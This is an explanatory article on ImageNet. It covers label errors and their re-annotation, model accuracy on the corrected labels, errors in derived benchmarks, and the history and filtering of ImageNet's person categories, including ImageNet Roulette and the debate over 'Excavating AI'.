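Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. The figure comes from sorting the images by how many labels the annotators gave them and whether the original label is one of those:

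| Labels from the annotators | Original label among them? | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One | No | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several | Yes | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several | No | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | No | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The three "No" rows add up to 2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886 = 6,036 images, or 12.1% of 50,000. Some of these errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others took research to confirm. The team traced one photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and confirmed that it shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake.

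A label that names one of several objects counts as correct here. Of the 50,000 images, 16,666 (33.3%) have more than one label, a much higher share than in earlier re-annotations. The table compares four projects, using counts that Volkov's team compiled. An original label counts as wrong if the annotators did not accept it, including when they accepted no label for the image.

| Project | Images covered | Original label wrong | Several valid labels |
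|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues (2020) | 20,000 | 5% | 18% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 18% | 22% |
| ReaL | 50,000 | 15% | 15% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 12% | 33% |

Volkov and colleagues attribute their high multi-label rate to starting with a rule of labelling everything. ReaL's rate is low because its raters looked for additional objects only in the 24,889 images on which the models had disagreed. About 29% of those images had several labels. Multiple names for one object explain only a little of ReImageNet's figure. A woollen cardigan, for example, gets both "cardigan" and "wool", but just 912 of the 16,666 images have several labels for this reason alone.

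Projects with similar totals can still disagree about individual images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a study from Meta, found that ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is correct for 86% of images. By Guo's count, which leaves out images marked "not sure", ReImageNet rejects 11.1% of the original labels and ReaL rejects 15.7%. Together, these figures imply that both reject only about 6.4% of the labels. ReImageNet therefore accepts more than half of the labels that ReaL rejects, so the overall error rate is better established than the list of wrong labels.

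### Scoring a model on the new labels

ReImageNet's accuracy measure builds on ReaL's. For image i, let Lᵢ be the set of labels from the annotators. Let Lᵢ* be the same set plus any category that the team treats as equivalent to one in it. The model's first guess, pᵢ, earns αᵢ = 1 if it is in Lᵢ* and αᵢ = 0 if not. If I is the set of all images and N the set with no valid label, the accuracy is

Acc = (1/|I \ N|) Σ αᵢ,

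where the sum runs over the images in I but not in N.

For example, a photograph of a laptop on a desk might have the original label "desk" and the annotators' set {desk, laptop}. The team treats "laptop" and "notebook" as equivalent, so the extended set is {desk, laptop, notebook}. A model that predicts "notebook" scores 1 under the extended set but would have scored 0 under the original label. A model that predicts "monitor" scores 0 under both.

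Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label:

| Model | Kind | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 1 → 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 | 2 → 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 3 → 5 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Image–text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 4 → 3 |
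| DINOv3 | ImageNet labels | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 | 5 → 7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Image–text | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 | 6 → 4 |
| SigLIP | Image–text | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Language | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 8 → 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Language | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 9 → 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Language | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 | 10 → 10 |

The models marked "ImageNet labels" learned from the labelled training set, except DINOv3, which compares each new picture with it. Image–text models, like OpenCLIP, match a picture to category names. The multimodal language models produced a free-form description of each picture, and the researchers matched it to the category with the closest name.

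### Why language models gain most

When an image contains several objects, its ImageNet label names only one, and a language model has no information about which. Models trained on ImageNet's training set are better at predicting the labelled object, so their accuracy can rise less when any valid answer counts as correct.

Models have also learned some of the labelling errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested models on an earlier part of the re-annotation, which covered 625 categories and left out most of the hard-to-identify wildlife. The annotators rejected the original label on 2,972 images that had at least one other valid label. The reported accuracies imply that EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 61% of these images and GPT-4o on about 38%. EVA-02 therefore loses about as many points as it gains when it is scored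 against the new labels instead of the old ones. If the annotators wrongly rejected some of the original labels, some of the errors that EVA-02 seems to have learned are correct answers.

In that earlier study, the language models' scores rose by 6.0 to 10.8 points. The gains were larger partly because the researchers counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid label. ReImageNet leaves these images out. They reported that the new labels almost halved the gap between the best language model and the best supervised one. On the full ImageNet-1k set, the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 shrank by about a quarter, from 18.8 points to 13.7.

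The question format affects a model's score about as much as the labels do. With the original labels, GPT-4o scored 70.9% when it described pictures freely and 76.4% when it chose from a list of all 1,000 categories. A language model's low score on ImageNet thus comes partly from converting its words into ImageNet's categories.

### Whether the ranking changes

In ReImageNet's results, the top two models and the bottom three keep their ranks, while all five in between change places. Those five originally scored within about two points of each other. This fits the idea that label errors rarely reverse large differences between models but can change the order of models with similar scores.

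Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models and found even less change in the overall order when they corrected or removed the errors they had confirmed. But when they scored the models only on the 1,428 images for which workers preferred the suggested label, the order nearly reversed. NASNet-large, the best of the 34 at matching the wrong labels, fell to 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last place to first. The researchers suggest that larger models pick up more of the patterns in the labelling errors. Their comparison may favour some models, however, because a ResNet-50 suggested every corrected label.

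They also calculated how common such images would have to be to affect a choice between models. The 1,428 images make up 2.9% of the test set after removing images without a clear answer. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9%. Few carefully built benchmarks have that many errors, but the researchers expect many companies' own datasets to be noisier than ImageNet.

ReImageNet lets a model name any object in a crowded scene, but this seems to make little difference to scores. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on images with one label and 92.3% on images with six or more, perhaps because crowded scenes are also harder. As a stricter test, Volkov's team cut out 38,628 areas that each contain exactly one labelled object. EVA-02 falls to 77.8% on these, and the giant version of SigLIP 2 takes first place with 78.9%. The cut-out pictures are unlike the ones EVA-02 trained on, so its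 lower score may be due more to missing context than to the stricter scoring.

### Errors in benchmarks built from ImageNet

Researchers have built many other test sets from ImageNet-1k. Some reuse the validation images, for example with added blur, and inherit their wrong labels. Others keep the list of categories but collect new images, which can introduce new errors.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the minimum number of wrong labels in six benchmarks. One was ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older model had got wrong. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer on 3,541 of its images, and that answer differed from the benchmark's label 14.80% of the time. On ImageNet-1k images from the same categories, the models' shared answer differed from ReImageNet's labels 2.57% of the time, which indicates how often both make the same mistake. The team attributed the difference of 12.23 percentage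 points to wrong labels, which gives a minimum of 433 mislabelled images in ImageNet-A.

| Benchmark | New images | Images | Minimum wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled a model | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | Repeat of the original collection | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
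| CounterAnimal | Animals against varied backgrounds | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other imitations | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |

These are minimums because they exclude every image on which the two models disagree. The ImageNetV2 estimate assumes that the models are as reliable on new images as on old ones. That assumption is riskier for ImageNet-A, whose makers deliberately chose difficult photographs.

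Guo studied hard benchmarks built by keeping the images that models get wrong. This filter also collects mislabelled images, because a correct prediction is scored as an error when the label is wrong. None of the 66 supervised models in the study predicted the given label for 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Among those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set.

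The relation behind this is θ = πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, f is the share of all images that the filter keeps, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that it keeps, and θ is the share of wrong labels afterwards. With π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and θ = 61%, c is about 21%, so the filter kept roughly one in five wrongly labelled images but only about one in sixty correctly labelled ones. The effect also appears in ImageNetV2, where human re-annotation in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* found wrong labels on 67% of the images that all 66 models failed on.

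The published benchmark ImageNet-Hard has this problem. Its makers kept images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed-in versions. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched 5,464 of these to a clear verdict in ReImageNet. For 32% of the matched images, none of the benchmark's accepted answers is correct. The makers had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

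The measured error rate was much lower for ImageNet-A. One person labelled a sample of 200 images without seeing any model's answers and could decide on 140, of which 10% had a wrong label. The uncertainty range of 5% to 16% includes the original validation set's error rate of 11.1%. After the filtering, people selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, which may have removed many errors. But the labeller could not decide on the other 60 images, so the sample's true error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

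How much correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels changed scores depended on the scoring rule. When Guo added the correct labels but still accepted the wrong ones, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet images rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When only correct labels counted, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that had a correct label. Under this stricter rule, the model gained points for answers previously marked wrong but lost points it had earned by naming things that weren't in the image. None of the top ten models moved more than two places in the ranking under the stricter rule.

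Most of these benchmarks will probably never be fully re-annotated, but estimating an error rate takes far less work than fixing every label. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which experts first check the groups of labels that contribute most to the uncertainty in the estimate. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it typically needed 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, while a standard statistical guarantee required 4,154.

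### Models as annotators

The ReImageNet team's experience suggests that current models are good at finding labels that people miss. In the 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, annotators reviewed difficult images again where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. They were shown GPT-4o's answer, SigLIP 2's answer, the original label and their own, without knowing which was which. In about half the cases, they switched to GPT-4o's answer or added it to theirs. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone does better than untrained crowd workers, and trained people working with a model do better than either.

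Models are less dependable when they judge labels without people. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet images that other models had got wrong, the pair found 68% of the errors recorded in ReImageNet, and 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 errors that the human annotator had identified, so anyone relying on them alone would have concluded that the dataset was almost free of errors.

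Suggestions can also influence annotators. An annotator who sees "sidewinder" at the top of a list may stop looking for other snakes. ReImageNet hides which model made a suggestion, but that does not remove this effect. If similar models are later tested on the resulting labels, their scores could be higher because of this influence. The effect probably explains little of the language models' gain of 5 to 6 points so far, since their suggestions were used only in the second pass, which the team expects to produce minor changes.

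All seven annotators came from Europe (Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia) and had to learn about some categories online, such as the abaya, a robe that many Muslim women wear. None was a wildlife expert, though more than a quarter of the categories are wild animals. Among these animals, Luccioni and Rolnick's experts had found the original crowd workers least reliable on reptiles. The annotators shared one table of definitions, so a mistake in it would affect every image in the category, and comparing their answers would not expose it.

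### The training set

ReImageNet covers only the validation images. The 1.28 million training images still have their original labels, and ReImageNet's definitions may not fit these images because the annotators based the definitions on validation images. Labelling the training set at the same pace would take more than 25 times as much work.

Attempts to clean the training set have relied on models. Beyer and colleagues divided the training images into ten parts, trained a model on nine of them and had it predict the labels of the tenth, then repeated this for each part. They removed every image whose label differed from the prediction, about 10% of them. A ResNet-50 trained on the rest for the usual 90 passes through the data scored 76.4% on the original validation labels, up from 76.0%. With 900 passes, the gain was larger, from 75.9% to 77.4%, probably because a network that sees a wrong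 label hundreds of times starts to memorise it. This method must also discard some correctly labelled images that the model found difficult, and it keeps any error that the model learned from the other nine parts.

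## The person categories and the criticism of them

Full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, which made up 13% of all its categories. They held 1,177,284 photographs, about 8.3% of its images, or an average of 416 per category compared with 650 for the whole collection. The categories included "snob", "failure" and "selfish person". An annotator with enough time can find out whether a photograph shows a viper or a sidewinder, but nobody can find out in the same way whether a person fits one of these labels.

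Many of these categories were ordinary, such as trumpeter, gymnast, beekeeper and great-niece. Crawford and Paglen report that the largest was "gal", with 1,664 images, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". Other categories sorted people by race, nationality, religion, wealth, sexual behaviour or moral character. Some of the names were racial or sexual slurs. Yang and colleagues on the ImageNet team identify these in their paper only by WordNet number.

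### How insults became labels

Dictionaries have good reason to include insults, which readers may need to look up. WordNet's entry for an insult explains what people mean by the word. When the ImageNet team paired that entry with photographs, the insult became a description of the people in them.

In 2009 the team tried to keep such words out by removing every synset whose gloss marked it as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". An insulting name could still pass if its gloss described the kind of person meant without using one of those words. All the synonyms in a synset also share one gloss, so crude words could get in alongside a neutral one. The synset for "alcoholic", for example, also contains "boozer", "lush" and "souse".

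Labels such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist" can be wrong or harmful when applied to a stranger's photograph, but no list of warning words would have caught them because they are not insults. The team's procedure treated them like any other category, so crowd workers looked for separatists among search results in the same way as they looked for objects such as strawberries.

Almost none of this applies to ImageNet-1k, because none of its three person categories is a judgement of anyone's character. Crawford and Paglen write that the contest's categories included no people, but they overlook these three.

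### ImageNet Roulette

The researcher Kate Crawford, of New York University's AI Now Institute, and the artist Trevor Paglen brought the person categories to public attention in September 2019. Their exhibition *Training Humans* opened in Milan on 12 September, and a web app called ImageNet Roulette let anyone upload a photograph and receive a label.

Leif Ryge of Paglen's studio developed the software. The studio trained a neural network on only the images and labels of the person categories, leaving out proper nouns. When a user uploaded a photograph, a separate program searched it for faces. The network classified each face found, and the app returned the photograph with a labelled box around each one. If there were no faces, the network classified the whole scene.

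Know Your Meme's *ImageNet Roulette* traces the app's spread on Twitter to a post of 15 September. Two days later, Newcomb's *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself* (2019) invited Fortune readers to try it. Paglen told Axios, for *The world through AI's eye*, that people were soon using the app more than a million times a day.

Some of the results were just odd, such as "flibbertigibbet" for an Axios journalist, and "pipe smoker" and "flight attendant" for an editor at The Verge. Others were much worse. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* reported that the app put two white BuzzFeed News staff members in categories unrelated to race, but classified many people of colour only by ethnicity, sometimes with racist labels.

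The way the app worked partly explains this. A network of this kind has to pick a category from its list. If "trumpeter" gets a probability of 3% and every other category gets less, the network outputs "trumpeter", even though the other categories have a combined probability of 97%. The training photographs also often showed more than a face. A picture of a trumpeter usually includes a trumpet, but the network received only the face from the user's photograph. Many of the job labels were therefore probably little better than guesses.

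Skin colour, by contrast, is visible in a face. Sharlach (2020), in *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, reports that dark-skinned people were underrepresented in most of the person categories the ImageNet team examined. A network trained on such pictures could learn to link dark skin with the categories named after ethnic groups, while light skin would fit almost any category. This would explain the pattern BuzzFeed News described, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation.

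A label that looked right could still be a mistake. The Axios reporter's results were "Bedouin" and "beard". In WordNet, the person category "beard" refers to someone who diverts suspicion from another person. The crowd workers had presumably accepted pictures of facial hair for it, just as they had accepted sunglasses for "sunglass".

### What the app could show about real systems

Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, describes the project as a provocation that lets the training set "speak for itself". That is a fair description of the list of labels, because the insults were in the data and a standard network learned to apply them. But the label a particular face received also depended on the studio's choices, such as training only on people and classifying faces without their surroundings.

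The app's results were not evidence that any product in use gave such answers. A model trained on ImageNet-1k can only assign that set's 1,000 categories, so it cannot label anyone a failure. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, connects the results with the use of facial recognition by police, employers and schools. But facial recognition normally identifies people by comparing their faces with stored photographs, which does not require categories of character. Ruiz also writes that "ImageNet technology" classified the users, but ImageNet is a collection of pictures, and the classifier was the studio's.

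According to Axios, some AI experts complained that the app gave a false impression of the dataset. Sharlach, writing for Princeton, says that researchers rarely used the person categories. Crawford and Paglen agree that people typically used ImageNet to recognise objects, but they stress that the categories were public for ten years and that outsiders can't see how companies classify images. Both points are true, but the essay names no deployed product trained on the person categories, so harm through such products is possible but undocumented.

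The person categories were rarely used, but AlexNet's makers first trained one version of the model on the full ImageNet, which included them. They then adapted it to the contest's 1,000 categories, after which it could no longer return the names of any others.

Some people who uploaded a selfie to the app were labelled with a slur. Gat (2019), writing in the art magazine Frieze, found the project's bluntness offensive but accepted that people understood its serious point. Crawford and Paglen say the offensive results were deliberate, because people rarely get to see how an AI system has classified them.

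### The argument of "Excavating AI"

Crawford and Paglen set out their case in *Excavating AI*, which they published online with the exhibition. They divide a training set into three layers: the taxonomy, the categories and the individual labelled images. In their view, each layer contains political judgements, meaning that somebody decided how to divide up the world and could have decided differently.

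Crawford and Paglen's best example from the taxonomy is the category for intersex people, which was under "bisexual", itself a subcategory of "sensualist". Every picture of an intersex person therefore also counted as a picture of a sensualist. Correcting the labels on individual pictures would not have changed this. Crawford and Paglen compare it to the Library of Congress, which until 1972 filed books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes".

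Crawford and Paglen object that categories such as "debtor" and "snob" make sense as image labels only if debtors or snobs look alike. ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although a promotion does not change a person's appearance. Crawford and Paglen see this as a return of physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's features reveal their character.

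"Excavating AI" describes a photograph of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". These examples were hand-picked, and the paper gives no estimate of how common such labels were. Another of its examples is unfair. It presents the label "toy", on a photograph of a toddler in torn clothes holding a dirty doll, as a crude summary of the scene, but ImageNet's workers had only confirmed that the picture contained a toy. The label "snob" is harder to defend, because by the same rule it means that workers had agreed the picture contained a snob.

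Crawford and Paglen conclude that deleting offensive terms is not an adequate remedy, since somebody still decides which of the remaining words apply to whom. The ImageNet team's findings largely support them. "Bahamian" is a harmless word, but Yang and colleagues found that its pictures mostly showed people in traditional costumes, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The team also warns that an inoffensive label may still be impossible or unethical to infer from a photograph. It cites Stock and Cissé, who found that models trained on the contest images made errors consistent with racial stereotypes. Those models had only three person categories, so removing slurs from the full collection would not have helped.

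Deleting a category does prevent a classifier trained on the cleaned data from returning that category's name. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the team's plan to remove categories as a first step, but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problems.

Crawford and Paglen's argument that all classification is political is less useful for deciding which categories to keep, because it applies to "swimmer" as much as to "failure". Yet Yang and colleagues suggest that identifying swimmers could be justified in a system that monitors their safety, and whether someone is swimming is usually visible. Crawford and Paglen also place nouns on a scale from descriptive to judgemental, and criticise ImageNet for ignoring it. That scale is a better test because it separates "swimmer" from "failure".

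### Lyons's critique

Crawford and Paglen introduce their three layers with a different dataset, JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression). It has 213 photographs of ten women posing expressions such as anger and surprise. One of its makers, Michael Lyons of Ritsumeikan University, objected to their account of the dataset and their use of the pictures.

The essay describes JAFFE as a training set for recognising emotions, built on the assumption that a face reliably shows what a person feels. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, replies that he and his colleagues made it in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how people perceive expressions. They trained no classifier for that study and made no claim about what the women photographed felt. Lyons acknowledges that other researchers later used JAFFE to train and test classifiers.

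In a longer rebuttal, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) points to information that the essay leaves out. Sixty observers had rated every picture for each of six expressions, and a file supplied with the dataset included a warning that expressions are always mixtures. Observers gave "fear" the highest rating for only 25% of the pictures in which the women had posed fear. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one pose as anger. These figures support Crawford and Paglen's general point that the meaning of an image depends on who is looking. They also show that JAFFE's makers had measured the problem that the essay accuses them of ignoring.

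Lyons also complains that Crawford and Paglen exhibited more than a hundred JAFFE pictures without asking the women or the researchers. The terms of use allowed only non-commercial scientific research, but the Milan exhibition sold tickets and a catalogue, and a second show was part of a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. Photographs of the displays taken by visitors and the press spread online. Getty Images offered one that clearly showed a woman's face for sale until Lyons persuaded the company to take it down. He accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard, because their essay criticises dataset makers for using people's photographs without their consent.

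The Fondazione Prada, which hosted the Milan exhibition, answered in a letter that the use did count as non-commercial scientific research. Crawford had told an interviewer that people who recognised themselves could have their pictures removed. Lyons responds that consent has to come beforehand, and that he did not learn how widely the pictures had spread until after both shows had closed. When Crawford and Paglen republished the essay in the journal AI & Society in June 2021, Lyons found the text nearly unchanged. That November, the journal's editor removed one figure and replaced part of another because of copyright and consent concerns.

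Lyons's criticisms weaken the essay's general account of training sets and its authors' standing to lecture others on consent, but they do little to weaken its case against the person categories. Lyons himself calls some of the labels "bizarre and demeaning". His main doubt is whether better categories would achieve much. He argues that even with a perfect taxonomy, surveillance systems would still give the watcher power over the watched.

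### Who prompted the changes

On 17 September 2019, while ImageNet Roulette was spreading, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 images of people. Many writers took this as a response to the app. Axios reported that ImageNet had "responded to the project", and Smithsonian Magazine called the announcement a "reversal". In 2025, R.H. Lossin's e-flux essay *Value in, garbage out* still attributed the disappearance of the person data to the publicity.

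The ImageNet team tells a different story. Its post describes a research project that had begun a year earlier, on 1 September 2018. Olga Russakovsky, one of the team's members, had been planning related work before that. McIntosh (2018), in *Making Smart Machines Fair*, reports that she and her Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan received a university grant that February, and that their first step would be to measure cultural bias in standard datasets. The main dates are as follows:

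| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Russakovsky and Narayanan receive a grant to study bias in computer vision | McIntosh |
| 1 September 2018 | The ImageNet team's project begins | Yang and colleagues |
| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of full ImageNet | Yang and colleagues |
| August 2019 | The team submits its paper for review | Yang and colleagues |
| 12 September 2019 | *Training Humans* opens in Milan | Crawford and Paglen |
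| 15 September 2019 | Roulette results begin to spread on Twitter | Know Your Meme |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces the removals | Yang and colleagues |
| 19 September 2019 | Date of *Excavating AI* | Crawford and Paglen |
| 27 September 2019 | Roulette's last day online | Ruiz |

The January date is the most useful, because the critics confirm it. Crawford and Paglen write that 1.2 million photographs of people became inaccessible that month, and they date the deletion of some categories to 24 January. The publicity in September therefore can't have caused the loss of access, although Lossin's essay claims it did. Crawford and Paglen's own closing statement on Roulette also fits poorly with their essay, because it describes the team as acting "after ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was". The plan to remove the images permanently was new in September.

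The team's post also includes results from work that must have taken longer than the few days since the app became popular, such as recording the apparent age, gender and skin colour of people in 13,900 photographs. The post refers to a year-long project, and Silicon Republic (2019) quoted that reference the day after the post appeared, so the team did not add it later.

There is less evidence about what started the project. Adarlo (2022), in *Olga Russakovsky receives NSF award to address bias in computer vision*, confirms that Russakovsky received more than $800,000 from the National Science Foundation in 2018 for research on AI bias. The award abstract, reproduced by Grantome, covers bias from how people put datasets together but doesn't mention ImageNet. These records show that she was working on the general problem well before Roulette, but they don't show when the team turned to the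 person categories.

The team also states in its post that it alone initiated the work. The paragraph containing that statement mentions the paper's publication in 2020, so the team must have revised the paragraph after September 2019, possibly in reply to the news coverage.

The two groups were in contact before the essay came out, and possibly before the announcement two days earlier. Crawford and Paglen had been studying training sets for two years, and their essay thanks Russakovsky among those who helped with feedback, research or conversations. They had also presented some of their work in public, including in a talk in Berlin on 12 January 2019, twelve days before the date they give for the deletions. Lyons cites that talk, but only for its treatment of the psychology of emotion. Either group could have influenced the other, and neither describes what they discussed.

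Roulette probably affected when the team went public. The team's post appeared five days after the exhibition opened, while the paper was still under review and unavailable to readers. Ruiz notes that the post doesn't mention the art project. Five months later, Sharlach credited Roulette with bringing "increased attention" to the problems, in an article for Princeton in which Russakovsky and her co-author Kaiyu Yang discuss their research.

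## How the person categories were filtered

The September 2019 announcement summarised a paper that Yang and colleagues presented at a conference in Barcelona the following January. They had filtered the 2,832 person categories, first removing those whose names might offend and then those whose names people find hard to picture. They then recorded who appeared in the remaining photographs.

### Marking words as unsafe

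Twelve graduate students from the team's own department applied the first filter. They came from four countries and included men and women. Each worked through a spreadsheet of category names and definitions, entering 0 for "offensive", 1 for "sensitive" or 2 for "safe". The instructions gave these rules:

| Mark | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Words that offend in any context | Racial slurs, profanity |
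| Sensitive | Race, culture, ethnicity or nationality | "Russian", "Asian" |
| Sensitive | Politics or religion | "Republican", "Christian" |
| Sensitive | Sex, gender or sexual orientation | "Woman", "Transgender" |
| Sensitive | Negative connotations | "Thief", "underling", "plutocrat" |

The students were to treat a word as having negative connotations if they would dislike having it applied to themselves. They had to read each definition, because a "lightweight" can be a person of little importance (unsafe) or a wrestler (safe). If in doubt, they were to choose one of the unsafe marks. The spreadsheet also started with a 0 in every row, so any category a student skipped would count as offensive.

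The students marked 1,593 categories as unsafe, and these contained 600,040 images. Ruiz reports that 438 of the categories were marked offensive and 1,155 sensitive. The sensitive categories, nearly three-quarters of the unsafe ones, were words such as "Anglo-Saxon", "theist" and "crossover voter" rather than insults.

The students don't seem to have applied the rules consistently. The instructions list "woman" as sensitive, yet "daughter", "sister" and "mother", which also indicate a person's sex, passed as safe. Yang and colleagues do not report how many students judged each category or how often they agreed. The team called the results preliminary because the meanings of words change, and planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report more categories.

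Other datasets had taken the same words from WordNet. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) compared the 1,593 categories with those of Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures, and found at least 315 still in use there, including "bad person", "orphan" and "enchantress".

### Rating how easily a word calls up a picture

The first filter left 1,239 categories, many of them harmless but not visible in a photo, such as "policyholder", "epidemiologist" and "great-niece". To find these, Yang and colleagues used imageability, a measure from the psychology of language defined as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Researchers calculate a word's imageability by averaging people's ratings of it.

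The team asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how easy each category was to picture, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Workers saw the category's synonyms and definition. The instructions gave "swimmer" as an example of a 5 and "perfectionist" as an example of a 1. They suggested a score in between for "professor", since professors share some features but can look very different.

To catch careless workers, the team mixed in 20 control questions with known answers. Ten of these words, including "skier", "nurse" and "bride", should get a 5, and ten others, including "agnostic", "delegate" and "namer", should get a 1. If xᵢ is the right answer to control question i, x̂ᵢ the worker's rating and Q the set of control questions the worker answered, the worker's error is

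Error = √( (1/|Q|) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

The team discarded all ratings from workers with an error of 2 or more. A worker who always chose 3, the middle rating, would be two points off each time and have an error of exactly 2, so their ratings would be discarded.

Some words need more ratings than others, so the team used a stopping rule. Once a category has at least four ratings, the rule compares the last three with all the earlier ones. If all three lie within one standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the earlier ratings' mean, collection stops, and the category's score is the average of all its ratings. Otherwise another worker rates the word and the check is repeated with the new last three. For a category that receives the ratings 3, 5, 4, 4 and 4, it works like this:

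| Ratings so far | Earlier ratings | Allowed range | Last three | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 4, 4 | 3 | 3 to 3 (mean 3, deviation 0) | 5, 4, 4 | Continue |
| 3, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 5 | 3 to 5 (mean 4, deviation 1) | 4, 4, 4 | Stop |

The score is 20/5 = 4.0. The team kept categories with a score of 4 or more, so this one narrowly stays. If the fifth worker had answered 3, collection would still have stopped, but the score would have been 3.8 and the team would have dropped the category.

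The team intended the rule to collect more ratings for ambiguous words, but strong disagreement can end collection early. Suppose the first two workers answer 1 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the allowed range covers the whole scale. Any three further ratings will fall within it, and collection stops at five. The average category received 8.8 ratings, which is still a small number when one answer can move a score across the threshold.

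The median score was 2.60. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "bookworm" 3.77, so both failed, while "cashier" (4.20), "skier" (4.50) and "rock star" (4.86) passed. The team chose the threshold of 4 after looking through the results, and told other researchers that they could change it. Together, the two filters had this effect:

| Stage | Categories removed | Images removed | Categories left | Images left |
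|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | – | – | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe words | 1,593 | 600,040 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | 158 | 133,697 |

Neither filter could have replaced the other. In the 2019 post, Yang and colleagues gave imageability results for all 2,394 categories the students had not marked as offensive, and 219 scored above 4. At most 158 of those were safe, so at least 61 were sensitive but easy to picture.

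### Why "daughter" scored 5.0

"Daughter" received the highest possible score and "sister" got 4.6, although nothing in a photograph of a girl or woman shows that she is someone's sister. Yang and colleagues suggest that workers thought of their own daughters and sisters. The team acknowledged that, for an image dataset, whether a word describes something a camera can record matters more than how easily it brings a picture to mind. They used the latter because psychologists already had a tested way of measuring it.

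Search engines can also hide the problem by returning similar-looking pictures for a word that doesn't describe an appearance. For "Bahamian", they returned pictures of traditional costumes, though an ordinary photograph of someone from the Bahamas doesn't show where the person is from. Kaiyu Yang, the paper's lead author, told Sharlach that workers who choose from a large set of candidates feel pressure to select something and tend to select stereotypical pictures. Under the students' instructions, "Bahamian" should have failed the first filter anyway because it is a nationality.

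Categories that passed both filters have the same fault. "Mother" (4.3) contains mainly women holding children, and "beekeeper" (4.6) mainly people with bees. A search for "beekeeper" is unlikely to return a photograph of a beekeeper in a supermarket, and a crowd worker would have no reason to accept it.

### Testing imageability with a classifier

Stereotyped pictures might be easy for a model to learn, so models could do well on the categories that make least sense as image labels. To test this, the team trained a neural network, ResNet-34, on 143 of the safe categories, each with at least 1,000 images and no subcategories. They used 700 images from each category for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing.

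The network classified 55.9% of the test images correctly, where random guessing would get 0.7%. Its accuracy was 63.8% on the categories that scored 4 or more and 53.0% on the others. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23. That is unlikely to be due to chance, but it means that differences in imageability account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Four categories illustrate why the link is so weak:

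| Category | Imageability | Accuracy | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% | The pictures look alike and differ from other categories |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | A second category has the same name |
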